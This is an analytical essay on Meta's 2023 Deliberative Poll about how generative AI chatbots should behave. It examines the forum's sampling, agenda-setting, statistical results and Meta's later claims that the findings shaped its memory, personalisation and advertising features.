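# Meta's 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI: a Deliberative Poll on how chatbots should behave

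## How the forum worked and whom it represented

On the weekend of 28 and 29 October 2023, Meta held an online consultation with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States on how AI chatbots should behave. It used a method called Deliberative Polling. Participants answered a survey, read balanced background material, talked in small groups, questioned experts and then answered the survey again. A control group of 1,108 other people answered both surveys without receiving the material or joining the discussions. Meta calls its public consultations Community Forums. It ran this one with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that applies behavioural science to policy.

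The forum's guiding question was "What principles should guide generative AI's engagement with users?", according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum on Generative AI* page. Generative AI produces new text, images or sound from patterns in large amounts of data. The Behavioural Insights Team divides the discussion into two themes: how chatbots should offer guidance, and how they should interact with people and help people interact with each other. Participants considered a list of proposals under these themes, such as that chatbots should be as humanlike as possible if the user is informed. They rated most of the proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report 38 proposals on the agenda and compare ratings for 36 in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, the official Stanford report.

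In June 2023, Meta's *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (2023) announced a forum on the principles people want to see in new AI technologies. Meta had already run a pilot on climate misinformation and a much larger forum on bullying in the metaverse, its virtual-reality worlds. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Broxmeyer (2024) describes the 2023 event as a complement to the advice Meta takes from experts and academics. Governments and civil society groups usually commission such exercises. According to Democracy Technologies, a publication whose reporter observed the forum, Meta's work with Stanford was the first time a private company had initiated a Deliberative Poll about its own products.

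### What an ordinary poll misses

James Fishkin, the Stanford political scientist who devised Deliberative Polling in the late 1980s, judges a public consultation by who gets a say and what kind of opinion they express. In *Strategies of Public Consultation*, Fishkin (2006) argues that a good opinion poll handles the first well and the second badly. A random sample can mirror the population, but most people in it have thought little about most policy questions. Fishkin explains this with Anthony Downs's idea of rational ignorance. A person with one vote among millions gains almost nothing by studying an issue, because that vote will not change the result.

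People also answer poll questions on which they have no opinion. When George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked Americans about the fictional "Public Affairs Act of 1975", large percentages gave a view. Questions about chatbots were likely to produce such phantom opinions in October 2023, because ChatGPT had been public for less than a year and few people can have had a settled view on whether a chatbot should draw on a user's national organizations.

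Each part of Fishkin's remedy addresses a particular fault. Random sampling keeps organized groups from taking over, as they can when anyone may join. When *Time* magazine invited votes for the person of the century, a campaign in Turkey put Atatürk first in every category, including greatest entertainer. Balanced briefing materials counter true statements that mislead by omission. For example, "clean coal" looks good compared with dirty coal, but much less so compared with wind. Small groups give people a reason to make the effort, since each person has one voice in about fifteen. Experts who disagree with each other then answer the groups' questions.

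The final survey records considered opinion, which is what people think after learning about an issue and hearing the opposing arguments, whether or not they have changed their minds. Fishkin acknowledges that this is a counterfactual, because hardly anybody outside the room will study the subject as closely. In a 2003 Deliberative Poll on American foreign policy, 18% of participants knew at the start that foreign aid took 1% or less of the federal budget, and 64% knew afterwards. The group had initially wanted to cut aid, but by the end a majority wanted to raise it. Fishkin argues that the rest of the public should take such a conclusion seriously.

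Fishkin himself says the claim holds only if the sample resembles the population and the deliberation caused the changes in opinion. The control group is meant to test the second condition, but it also matters for the first.

### The weekend, step by step

Before the event, participants completed the first survey and received a 50-page information pack on the forum's purpose, the basics of how chatbots work and the topics for discussion. The Behavioural Insights Team says it created the educational materials. Chang and colleagues add that an advisory committee vetted the materials and supplied many of the experts. They call the committee distinguished but do not name its members, so an outsider cannot tell whether any of Meta's critics sat on it.

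Each day, participants joined an online session of about three hours. They first talked in small groups of about 8 to 12 people, then attended a plenary in which six AI experts answered questions. Each country deliberated separately and in its own language.

The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, a video-conferencing website with built-in moderation software, ran the discussions with no human moderator in the rooms. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, who built the platform with others at Stanford, explain how it works in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026). The software fills each room with people picked at random from those who have arrived. After instructions and introductions, a recorded voice announces the first item, and arguments for and against it appear beside the video. All microphones start muted. A participant who wants to talk presses a button and, if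 somebody else is speaking, joins a queue that everyone can see. Each turn lasts up to 45 seconds. Anyone may interrupt for 15 seconds, which people mostly do to report a bad connection or ask for clarification.

If nobody speaks for 20 seconds, the software shows the whole room a written nudge. Someone who has been quiet for longer, typically three minutes, gets a private nudge, and some of these quote the argument that the group has discussed least. Participants can also call a vote on moving to the next item. The vote passes if more than half of those who respond, and at least two people, are in favour. The software moves the room on automatically when an item has run to 120% of its allotted time. Human supervisors can follow live transcripts and intervene if someone uses abusive language.

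The platform normally reserves the last 15 minutes of a discussion for preparing questions for the experts. Each participant may write one. The group ranks the questions, and the software combines the rankings with a Borda count, which gives a question more points the higher each person places it. Starting with the top question, the group suggests improvements and the person who wrote it edits the wording. The group then picks two questions for the plenary through two more rounds of ranking. Participants had some control over what the experts talked about, although the organizers had already chosen the experts and written the arguments on the screen.

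The reporter from Democracy Technologies watched one group discuss a proposal to let informed users do as they like with chatbots, including having romantic relationships with them. One person mentioned the film *Her* and saw no problem. Another found the idea creepy, but added that it might do less harm than prostitution. Many participants did not understand that they could give up the rest of their 45 seconds, so groups sat through silences that a human moderator would have cut short. Some people kept their cameras off and contributed nothing while the reporter was watching, despite repeated nudges. Some were confused about why Meta was consulting them and what would happen to the results. The reporter, who saw only a few rooms, judged that enough of the discussion was substantive for the format to have a future.

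The platform's attendance data suggest that people spent less time in discussion than scheduled. Gelauff and colleagues list 166 rooms, 1,602 people assigned to them and 3.8 hours of scheduled room time for a typical participant. (Their headcount is higher than 1,545 because it includes people who did not complete both surveys.) Participants spent a total of 3,243 hours in the rooms, or about two hours each, a little over half of what the organizers had planned. The totals don't show whether people skipped a day, came late or dropped out. Any change of mind credited to the deliberation therefore followed an average of about two hours of small-group talk, plus the pack and the plenaries.

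The lack of a moderator may matter less than the silences suggest. Gelauff and colleagues cite a Finnish experiment that randomly assigned people to deliberate in person with a moderator, on ordinary video chat with a moderator, or on this platform without one. Opinions shifted to a similar degree in all three groups.

### Recruitment and weighting

The polling company YouGov recruited the participants. It interviewed about 4,000 adults in each country for a baseline survey and asked whether they would be interested in a series of online discussions. About a third said yes. Some of them were invited to the forum, and the rest became the control group.

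| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewed | 4,003 | 4,272 | 3,987 | 4,082 | 16,344 |
| Expressed interest | 1,533 | 1,296 | 1,290 | 1,357 | 5,476 |
| Invited to deliberate | 1,061 | 1,005 | 940 | 968 | 3,974 |
| Took part | 336 | 402 | 414 | 393 | 1,545 |
| Share of invited who took part | 31.7% | 40.0% | 44.0% | 40.6% | 38.9% |
| Assigned to control group | 472 | 291 | 350 | 389 | 1,502 |
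| Controls who completed | 362 | 236 | 272 | 238 | 1,108 |
| Share of controls who completed | 76.7% | 81.1% | 77.7% | 61.2% | 73.8% |

The organizers had aimed for 200 participants per country and got nearly double. Measured against everyone YouGov interviewed, 9.4% took part.

The official figures contain some minor errors, none of which affect the findings. Chang and colleagues give Spain's interview count as 3,897 in their text and 3,987 in their table. The table's number is probably right, because the overall total of 16,344 adds up only with that number. Their counts of German and Spanish participants are also inconsistent by a few people.

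Because YouGov recruited each national sample independently, Chang and colleagues ask readers to treat the event as four separate deliberations. The relevant sample sizes are therefore the national ones, which range from 336 to 414. Results from four countries also do not represent world opinion, although *Navigating the Future of AI*, the announcement from Stanford CDDRL, which houses the lab, refers in its subtitle to the views of "the global public".

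YouGov then weighted the answers so that people from under-represented groups counted for more. It used raking, which adjusts the weights to match the sample to the population on one characteristic at a time. Each adjustment can slightly upset the previous ones, so the cycle is repeated until all the characteristics match. The targets were the combined distribution of age and gender and the distribution of education. For the United States, YouGov also used race and took its targets from the 2019 American Community Survey, a large government survey. It weighted participants and controls separately.

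Weighting can greatly increase the influence of a few participants. Chang and colleagues give two education profiles of the Brazilian participants. In one, 7.74% had primary education or less, which is exactly 26 people out of 336 and so appears to be the unweighted share. In the other, the share is 21.7%. If the second figure is the weighted one, each of those 26 people counted as nearly three on average, and their views represented more than a fifth of the country.

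### Do the results generalize?

Chang and colleagues describe the participants as highly representative and write that the results generalize to each country's population because they are weighted. That inference is too strong, because the weights correct mainly for age, gender and education, and participants can differ from the population in other ways that affect what they think about chatbots.

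Participants selected themselves by joining an online panel open to anyone, saying that a discussion event interested them, and turning up. Fishkin warned about the first of these steps in 2006. Writing about another firm's volunteer panel, he called weighting volunteers' answers "fundamentally different" from methods in which researchers make the first approach. His early online Deliberative Polls used a random national sample and provided free computers to those who had none. YouGov's procedure falls between these two methods. Its panel members had volunteered for surveys in general, and YouGov then approached them about this event, so no campaign group could have packed the forum as the Turkish voters packed *Time*'s ballot.

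The sample is more likely to have been biased towards people who already liked the technology. In each country, between 59.5% and 64.2% of participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot before the forum, and none of the weights would correct for an excess of such users. Chang and colleagues partly address this by showing that users and non-users generally held similar views, except in the United States, where users were 20 to 30 percentage points more willing to let people use chatbots in any way they like.

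The main evidence on attitudes comes from comparing participants with controls before anyone deliberated. Across 36 proposals, chance alone would produce about two differences in each country at the usual 5% threshold, though the number can be higher because answers to related proposals are correlated. The two groups differed on 13 proposals in Germany, compared with three in Brazil, two in Spain and one in the United States, where the results were close to what chance would produce.

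Chang and colleagues reply that the German gaps were small and that both groups leaned the same way on every proposal. The largest gap was 1.1 points on the 11-point scale, on whether informed users may have romantic relationships with chatbots, and both groups averaged below the midpoint of 5. The reply is accurate, but many of the gaps point in a common direction. Before deliberating, the German participants were warier than the controls of chatbots that pass as human, of romance with chatbots, and of sources with poor human rights records, and more favorable toward peer-reviewed science and bodies such as the World Health Organization. The two groups also sometimes differed in how strongly they leaned. On whether chatbots should draw on a user's online activity to personalize their answers, the controls averaged 4.98, almost exactly neutral, while the participants averaged 4.04, which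 is mild opposition. The German averages probably overstate how cautious the wider German public was, by up to about a point on some proposals.

This check is also limited in all four countries because the controls came from the same pool of 5,476 people who had said they were interested. Comparing them with participants can show whether those who turned up differed from other interested people, but not how interested people differed from the two-thirds of YouGov's respondents who did not sign up. In his 2006 article, Fishkin described a stricter test, in which organizers compare the participants with everyone in the baseline survey. For now, the national results are best read as the considered opinion of people willing to spend a weekend discussing AI, adjusted to resemble their country in age, gender and schooling. They are much better than a web poll, but they support a weaker claim than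 the one in the Stanford report.

### Who set the agenda

Even a perfectly representative group of participants can only answer the questions it is given. According to Fishkin (2018), Deliberative Polling starts with an agenda put together by an advisory committee representing different points of view. Meta's forum departed from that model. Meta chose the four countries, all of which have large numbers of Meta users. Democracy Technologies reported that Meta's generative AI team, its governance team and the Stanford researchers chose the topics together. The advisory committee's reported role was to vet the briefing materials.

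Canning Malkin, an independent researcher and founding member of the Global Citizens' Assembly Network, told the same publication that government bodies rarely approach deliberation neutrally. They fit it to the politics of the moment, which limits what it can cover before anyone has picked the experts or the participants. Malkin sees the underlying issue as who holds power and how they want others to see them use it. The problem is sharper when a company consults the public about its own products, because the company decides which issues to open up and when, and voters cannot remove it. Meta also had not committed in advance to act on the answers.

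Meta replies that it builds its forums with deliberation experts, academics and civil society groups to reduce bias, and that it develops the reading material with Stanford and other outside experts. Under its published criteria, it looks for topics that are significant, involve hard trade-offs, and reach beyond a single product. In the 2023 forum, each proposal came with arguments on both sides. These measures protect against a slanted discussion of a given proposal, but they do much less to prevent bias in which proposals appear, because Meta wrote the criteria and two of its teams helped apply them. The only check at that stage was Stanford, which helped choose the topics but was also Meta's partner in running the event.

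To measure change, organizers of a Deliberative Poll must ask the same questions before and after deliberation, so participants cannot add or rewrite proposals partway through. For example, the event's public page named worker displacement among the risks of generative AI, and Chang and colleagues report that participants raised it too. But Chang and colleagues group the proposals under twelve headings, none of which concerns jobs, so participants had nothing on the subject to rate.

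## What participants concluded and what deliberation changed

By the end of the weekend, majorities in all four countries accepted chatbots that remember past conversations, imitate people or respond to a user's emotions, as long as the user knows. Proposals to allow memory or imitation without the user's knowledge did not win a majority in any country. The table shows the share of participants in favour after deliberation, using the weighted results from Chang and colleagues. They label a rating of 5 "in the middle", so "in favour" evidently means a rating of 6 or more. The total includes people who answered "don't know".

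| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations, user not informed | 30.2% | 24.7% | 37.9% | 34.0% |
| Use past conversations, user informed | 77.6% | 74.4% | 84.4% | 74.5% |
| Use past conversations, user informed and able to delete them | 83.4% | 81.4% | 87.8% | 78.0% |
| As humanlike as possible, even if user not informed | 23.6% | 14.8% | 18.8% | 18.7% |
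| As humanlike as possible, user informed | 63.4% | 57.9% | 61.5% | 51.7% |
| Use emotional cues, only if user informed | 68.0% | 76.3% | 69.2% | 61.3% |
| Friendly companionship only, no romance | 78.2% | 77.8% | 76.6% | 72.8% |
| Allow offensive answers, user informed | 49.7% | 41.9% | 50.8% | 50.7% |
| Draw on national organizations whatever their human rights record | 43.7% | 30.0% | 34.4% | 38.7% |
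| Draw on national organizations unless their views conflict with human rights | 61.3% | 70.4% | 68.1% | 62.4% |

### Approval with conditions

Telling users made the clearest difference on memory. Most participants accepted a chatbot that remembers users only if users knew about it. Support was 40 to 50 percentage points higher when the proposal said that they would know. Letting them see and delete their history as well added only another 3 to 7 points.

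However, the condition that users be informed required little of companies. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reprints the survey's exact wording, including a note telling participants that informing users meant "somehow reminding or notifying them" of the chatbot's design. A line in the terms of service might have met that definition. Chang and colleagues take the results as evidence that participants valued consent, but the memory proposal that participants rated involved notifying users, not asking for their consent.

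Two proposals concerned personalizing answers with other data, such as a user's online activity, but only one mentioned permission. Among Germans, 32.1% supported the proposal that did not mention permission and 58.4% supported the one that did. Among Americans, the figures were 43.4% and 70.6%. Majorities in Brazil (65.0%) and Spain (58.5%) supported the idea even when permission was not mentioned.

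Participants were also more willing to let people use a chatbot for help with their relationships if the other person knew. Between 52.1% and 61.6% would allow it in that case, compared with between 18.3% and 29.0% if the other person didn't know.

Respect for human rights was the condition that mattered when participants considered which sources chatbots should use, though it mattered much less in Brazil than elsewhere. Adding this condition to a proposal that chatbots use local organizations' perspectives raised support by 41 points in Germany but only 11 in Brazil. The Behavioural Insights Team, which analysed a sample of the discussions, also found that Brazilians put unusual weight on local perspectives. Yet 77.4% of Brazilians wanted chatbots to give the trade-offs on a topic "from the country in which they were created". If "they" means the chatbots, this would have given Brazilians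 an American view, since the best-known chatbots of 2023 were American. Some Brazilians may have thought "they" meant the trade-offs.

Even when users were informed, support for letting all chatbots give answers that some people might find offensive was about half in three countries and lower in Germany. Between 44.8% and 52.7% of participants would let an entertaining character give offensive answers, compared with 33.3% to 40.7% for an assistant. In Germany, 76.3% accepted a chatbot that responds to emotional cues, but only 56.2% accepted one that uses conversational tactics to draw out a user's deepest thoughts and feelings.

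### Disagreements and the effect of wording

Participants agreed that users should know they are talking to a bot, but not on how often it should tell them. At most 5% thought disclosure unnecessary, yet no option won a majority in any country. After deliberation, telling users once, when they register, was the most popular option everywhere, with 39% to 49%. Periodic reminders got 22% to 43%, and a reminder with every response got 6% to 27%. Opinion changed most visibly among Americans, whose support for a reminder with every response fell from 33.6%, when it was their most popular option, to 19%.

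Wording had a large effect on the questions about freedom of use. About 37% in each country agreed that informed users should be able to use chatbots "in any way they like, including romantic relationships". A proposal to let people interact with chatbots however they wish "within legal bounds", whether or not they are informed, won 63.7% in Brazil, 47.5% in Spain, 47.3% in Germany and 41.8% in the United States. Assuming that romance with a chatbot is legal, the second proposal permits everything the first does and drops the safeguard, so people who cared about users being informed should have liked it less. Either the mention of romance put participants off or the mention of the law reassured them, but the proposals differ in both respects, so the ratings don't show which.

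Based on a sample of the discussions, the Behavioural Insights Team reports that participants in Spain and Brazil felt strongly against romantic relationships with chatbots. But in the survey, 47.4% of participants in Spain and 45.7% in Brazil opposed the proposal that mentioned romance, slightly fewer than the 50.5% in Germany. The two sources may differ because a few forceful speakers can dominate a sample of discussions, while the survey also counts people who stayed quiet.

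Some participants supported proposals that are in tension. In every country, the share who wanted chatbots to stick to friendly companionship and the share who would allow romance add up to more than 100%, so at least 9% of Americans and 16% of Brazilians must have favoured both. The same calculation shows that at least 31% in each country favoured both letting chatbots remember past conversations if users are notified and having them give standardized answers that do not rely on user data. Chang and colleagues suggest that participants accepted personalization as an option but not as the default. This is plausible, but participants rated each proposal separately and never had to choose between them, as a developer would.

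Within some countries, opinions also differed sharply by age or gender, which national averages don't show. Before deliberating, Americans aged 44 and under were about 20 to 40 points more willing than older Americans to let people use chatbots for romance, for help with human relationships, and for any legal purpose. These gaps were among the most persistent after deliberation. In Germany, around 60% of men and 35% of women would accept offensive answers in various circumstances, and deliberation barely narrowed the difference. In Spain, however, women moved closer to men's views on romance with chatbots, narrowing the gap from about 19 points to 12.

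The comparisons by education are much less reliable. Chang and colleagues report that Spaniards with no more than primary schooling were 30 to 40 points less supportive of predictable answers from informational chatbots, but that group was only about four people, or 0.98% of the Spanish participants.

### Which changes came from the forum

People can answer the same question differently a second time for reasons unrelated to deliberation, such as the news or simply having thought about the first survey. Chang and colleagues allow for this with a difference-in-differences, which is the participants' change in average rating minus the control group's change over the same period. On memory without notice, Brazilian participants moved from 5.08 to 4.02, while the controls moved from 5.75 to 5.85:

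(4.02 − 5.08) − (5.85 − 5.75) = −1.06 − 0.10 = −1.16

Using unrounded averages, Chang and colleagues estimate that the forum lowered Brazilian support by 1.148 points on the 0-to-10 scale.

Subtracting the control group's change from the participants' change can change the conclusion. Support for humanlike chatbots without notice fell significantly among participants in all four countries, by 0.42 to 0.69 points. But it also fell among the controls, by 0.50 points in Germany, and after the subtraction only the effect in Brazil (−0.52) remained significant. The method assumes that participants would have changed as much as the controls if they had not taken part. Nobody can check that assumption directly, and it is least secure in Germany, where the two groups differed on 13 proposals before deliberation.

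Chang and colleagues found 7 significant effects in Brazil, 8 in Germany, 11 in Spain and 4 in the United States, a total of 30 out of 144 tests at the 5% threshold. If the forum had changed nothing, chance would have produced about 7. They mention no correction for multiple tests, so some of the 30 are probably false positives.

Two of the 30 significant effects, one in Spain and one in the United States, should not count. Both are on the question of how often to disclose, which offered four options. Chang and colleagues nevertheless publish average "ratings" for it of between 2 and 3 and treat them as points on the 0-to-10 scale. Numbering the options 1 to 4 and counting "don't know" as 5 reproduces the participants' averages from the published percentages, in every country and in both surveys. A change in such an average has no clear meaning. The only baseline difference between American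 participants and controls is on the same question, so it should not count either. The remaining 28 effects out of 140 are still four times as many as chance would produce.

Ten of the effects pass a stricter threshold of 1%, where chance would produce one or two, and four pass at 0.1%. Three of those four concern memory: support for memory without notice fell in Brazil, and in Spain support rose for memory with notice (0.90) and for memory with notice and deletion (0.99). Relative to the controls, support for memory without notice fell in all four countries and support for memory with notice and deletion rose in all four, with each change significant in three. The forum strengthened a preference for openness about memory that participants already had. Because the four deliberations were separate, the agreement between them is better evidence of this than any single result.

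The fourth effect is less convincing. German support for drawing information mainly from the user's national organizations rose by 1.01 points relative to the controls, the largest effect in that country. However, the participants' average rose by only 0.48. The rest of the effect comes from a 0.53 drop in the average of the controls, who did not deliberate. The controls had started 0.70 above the participants, so much of the apparent effect could be the two groups converging from different starting points.

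Deliberation moved participants in Brazil and Spain in opposite directions on whether chatbots should draw on international organizations even when these conflict with local views. The effect was −0.55 in Brazil and +0.49 in Spain. Both effects are significant only at the 5% level, but they are evidence against the idea that the briefing material steered everyone towards one answer.

Most ratings did not change significantly relative to the controls. Chang and colleagues argue that these are results too, because participants kept their opinions after hearing the counter-arguments. This fits the definition of considered opinion. For example, Americans rated the proposal to limit chatbots to friendly companionship 7.50 before deliberation and 7.55 after. However, the tests could easily have missed small effects, since no effect smaller than 0.43 reached significance on the proposals rated from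 0 to 10.

Between the two surveys, the share of participants who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose by 7 to 12 percentage points in each country, so some of the changes in opinion may have come from trying a chatbot rather than from the discussions.

### Meta's headlines against the tables

When Meta released the results, Broxmeyer said one of the main findings was that a majority in each country thought AI had had a positive impact and that this view grew through deliberation. The share with positive views rose from 77.6% to 81.7% in Brazil, 56.4% to 61.0% in Germany, 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain and 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States, where it became a majority only after deliberation. But Chang and colleagues give no control-group figure for this question, so the cause of the rise is unknown. In a quote published by Stanford CDDRL, Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, nevertheless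 presents the shift as a sign of the value of informed discussion.

Participants also became more aware of AI's faults. The share of American participants who agreed that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose from 57.3% to 69.0%. In Germany, the share who agreed that chatbots raise privacy concerns rose from 59.1% to 68.8%.

Broxmeyer also wrote that participants' perspectives changed "by as much as 20.5%". That figure matches the gain on a question that tested knowledge, not views on policy. The share of German participants who correctly said what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate (to present false information as fact) rose by 20.5 percentage points, from 39.5% before the forum to 60.0% afterwards. The largest shift on a proposal in the national tables was about 16 points.

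Participants in Germany, Spain and the United States improved on all five knowledge questions. Brazilians improved on four, but their score on how chatbots work fell by 1.7 points. Again, there is no control group, although the improvement on hallucinations looks too large to come from retaking a quiz. Even after the event, only 37.3% of Americans could pick an accurate definition of how chatbots work, and only 21.2% of Spaniards knew what kind of data large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from. The information pack contained all the answers. Despite learning more, many participants gave their considered opinions without a firm grasp of the technology.

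On memory, Broxmeyer correctly reported that a majority supported using past conversations "as long as people are informed". Broxmeyer also reported that agreement rose as a result of the deliberations, but it rose only in Spain, from 73.1% to 84.4%, and in the United States, from 67.2% to 74.5%. It fell slightly in Brazil and Germany. The forum made no measurable contribution to the American rise, because the average rating rose by 0.09 among both participants and controls. Much of the increase in the American percentage came from fewer people answering "don't know". Broxmeyer's claim would have been close to correct for the proposal that also let users delete their history.

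The takeaway on humanlike chatbots is accurate, since a majority in each country supported them if users are informed. The American majority was thin, at 51.7%. On a separate question that did not mention informing users, only Spain had a majority for humanlike design.

### Convergence and reordering

Broxmeyer's remaining claim was that opinions often moved towards consensus. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) tested this by measuring the variance, or spread, of answers to the forum's 44 opinion questions. Variance fell on 40 questions among participants and on nearly all of them among controls. The median change was −9.3% for participants and −5.8% for controls. Answering a survey twice therefore seems to bring people's opinions somewhat closer together, and deliberation added a little to that effect.

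Averages and variance cannot show whether individuals reconsidered. A group can converge because everybody moves slightly towards the middle, or because some supporters become sceptics and some sceptics become supporters. Goyal and colleagues call the second pattern opinion mixing and measure it with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every pair of people. If one person was keener on a proposal than another in both surveys, the pair kept its order. The correlation is the share of pairs that kept their order minus the share that reversed it, so 1 means every pair kept its order.

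The correlation was lower for participants than for controls on 41 of the 44 questions, with a median of 0.327 for participants and 0.385 for controls. This means that about 66% of pairs kept their order on a typical question after deliberation, compared with 69% without it. The difference is small but very consistent across questions, although the same people answered all of them, so these are not 41 independent confirmations. Participants who began with extreme views also moved towards the average slightly more than similar controls did.

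Goyal and colleagues see the reordering as a sign of genuine reconsideration, but it could have other causes. The correlation would also have fallen if participants had answered more erratically the second time. In addition, the calculation pools the four countries, so Brazilians and Spaniards moving in opposite directions would change the overall order even if nobody changed places within either country. Better evidence on whether reasons change opinions comes from a 2021 deliberation at American colleges, where groups moved further towards the side their discussion favoured when speakers backed their points with examples. Goyal and colleagues could not repeat that analysis for the 2023 forum because its transcripts do not correspond neatly to the survey questions.

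In the control group, nearly a third of pairs swapped places, which suggests that many first answers were loosely held, as Fishkin's account of phantom opinions would predict. Deliberation also helped people form a view. The share of "no opinion" answers fell from 9.2% to 5.9% among participants and stayed at about 8% among controls.

A study by Hewitt and colleagues bears on how much of the change depended on meeting other people. They had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six AI models for about ten minutes, either about a policy topic or, in a control group, about travel. The topics included 34 proposals from the Meta forum. Average opinions on these tended to shift in the same direction as they had among the forum's American participants, and the travel conversations showed no such pattern. Reading arguments may therefore account for part of the forum's effect. The comparison is noisy, because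 few of the American shifts at the forum were distinguishable from those in the forum's control group. The spread of opinion narrowed at the forum but widened slightly after the AI conversations, although the widening was not significantly greater than in the travel group.

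## What Meta promised and what it did with the results

Meta's only firm commitment was to publish the forum's findings so that other companies, academics and the public could use them. It did not promise to follow them itself. In the June 2023 announcement, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the principles people wanted "could then help inform our systems". He also explained that AI companies give their models "values" against which a model can check its own outputs, and said these should reflect viewpoints from across society. This suggested that Meta might use the results in training, but Clegg did not commit the company to doing so.

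Meta had promised more the year before, when it announced its forum on the metaverse. In *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums*, Harris (2022) called the participants' recommendations "non-binding" but said Meta would publish a response and explain any action it took. Clegg did not repeat that promise for the AI forum.

Democracy Technologies reported that Meta had made no agreement about follow-up before the event. Public bodies usually make one with participants, although it often commits the public body only to "consider" the recommendations. Kris Rose, Meta's head of governance insights, told the publication that "the commitment is very real" and that the company was still working out how to use such input in its decisions.

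Meta and its partners released the results in April 2024. Broxmeyer wrote that Meta's teams had been reviewing the findings, which "can help plan for future work", but did not name any decision that had changed.

### Meta's claims of influence

Meta now claims much more. On a web page last updated in March 2026, *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, it credits the results with helping to shape "some of the most foundational choices" in the design of its generative AI products. Most of the detail is about strategy, such as how far chatbots should personalize their answers, what they should remember and how to take account of vulnerable users. Only two items come close to naming a product change: features that tell users about AI activity, "such as user notifications", and a more neutral default experience for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. Meta doesn't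 date either change or say which products it affected.

Good evidence of influence would be a specific decision that Meta could show it made because of a finding and would not have made otherwise. Outsiders can rarely establish what Meta would have done without the forum, but Meta could help them by describing a design it dropped because of the results, or an internal disagreement that the results settled. According to EPIC (2025), an American privacy group, Meta announced generative AI features across its apps on 27 September 2023, a month before the forum, so the forum cannot have influenced choices Meta had already made about those features.

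Meta connects the notifications to a real finding, the participants' preference for openness about data. However, companies also notify users for legal and commercial reasons, so nobody can tell whether the forum made a difference without knowing which notifications Meta means.

Meta's claim about neutral defaults is more specific. It says the forum helped a team of design and product experts make the decision. The closest match in the results is a proposal that chatbots be "predictable and inoffensive by default". Chang and colleagues report that support after deliberation ranged from 65.5% of participants in Germany to 73.3% in Brazil. At least 60% in every country had supported the proposal beforehand, so Meta's designers would have learned much the same from an ordinary survey.

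Memory is easier to check because Meta later released the feature. At the end of 2024, it began letting its assistant, Meta AI, remember details from one-to-one chats on WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025) said users in the United States and Canada could delete these memories at any time. Meta's current instructions for the Meta AI app and website describe a "Memory updated" notice that appears whenever the assistant saves a detail, even if the user didn't ask it to. Tapping the notice shows a list of what the assistant remembers. These controls closely match the forum's most popular proposal on memory, which combined notice with the right to delete.

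But OpenAI had already built something very similar. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) announced a test of memory that users could inspect, delete or turn off. It came out in February, two months before Stanford published the forum's results. By September ChatGPT was also showing a "Memory updated" notice, which OpenAI attributed to feedback from its own test. Meta could have copied a competitor's design or listened to its own users. The forum may have given Meta's staff another reason to choose that design, but the feature alone is not evidence that it did.

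### The metaverse forum and mute assist

Meta's most concrete claim is about its earlier forum on bullying and harassment in the metaverse, held in December 2022 with more than 6,000 people from 32 countries. Meta says this forum "played a direct role" in adding mute assist, a form of automatic speech detection, to the tools for people who build worlds on Horizon, its virtual-reality platform.

This claim at least involves a named product, mute assist, and the timing fits. Meta began testing it in Horizon Worlds in October, apparently of 2023, about four months after Stanford published the metaverse results. Users could choose a level of protection, and the software would then either mute other people's swearing or show a button for muting them quickly. Meta's release notes describe a setting for users, but its claim about the forum refers to a tool for creators, so the claim may concern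 a later version.

Speech detection is harder to connect to a finding. Participants rated 56 proposals, and *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab* summarizes the main ones without mentioning speech detection. The summary focuses on private spaces. Support for giving platform owners access to video from those spaces rose from 59% to 71%, and support for warning users who enter a space with repeated bullying rose from 76% to 85%. On its page about the event, Meta calls it a pilot to establish "proof of concept" and does not report whether it adopted either idea.

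Meta was also working on abusive speech before the forum. By June 2022, Horizon Worlds had added a "voice mode" that garbled what strangers said (Hummel, 2022). Mute assist could have been the next step in that work. Meta's claim is plausible and the best of those it has made, but the company has published nothing that would let an outsider confirm it.

### Later decisions on data and romance

Meta's later conduct on chatbot memory largely matched what participants wanted in 2023, but its record on other personal data is less consistent. This comparison cannot show what caused Meta's conduct.

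When Meta extended memory in January 2025, it also began personalizing the assistant's answers with information from elsewhere on its platforms. In Meta's example, the assistant suggests tickets for a country music show based on the user's home town from Facebook, the videos the user has watched and the fact that the user has children. Meta did not describe any step where users would give permission. It launched the feature in the United States and Canada. Among the forum's American participants, this kind of personalization had majority support only if the user permitted it.

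Meta (2025) announced in October that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI features to choose the posts and advertisements they see. Someone who chats about hiking might get advertisements for hiking boots. Meta began notifying users on 7 October and said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health, politics or sexual orientation to target advertisements. Nusca (2025), in *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads*, reported that users would be unable to opt out. However, Meta says it won't use AI chats on WhatsApp to personalize users' other Meta accounts unless they have linked their WhatsApp account to them. Naidu (2025), in *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, reported that Instagram's privacy policy changed accordingly on 16 December.

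EPIC objected that conversations with a chatbot are much more sensitive than ordinary behavioural data, since they can reveal relationships, mental health concerns and political views. It also complained that Meta had waited two years after launching its AI features to disclose this use of the conversations.

None of the forum's proposals mentioned advertising, so it did not test opinion on using conversations with chatbots to target ads. Participants considered whether chatbots should use past conversations "to offer the best user experience", and someone who agreed with that may well have objected to using them for advertising. Meta told people what it was doing, which was the condition that mattered most to participants on memory. But it did not get users' permission, which was the condition that mattered to them on other personal data.

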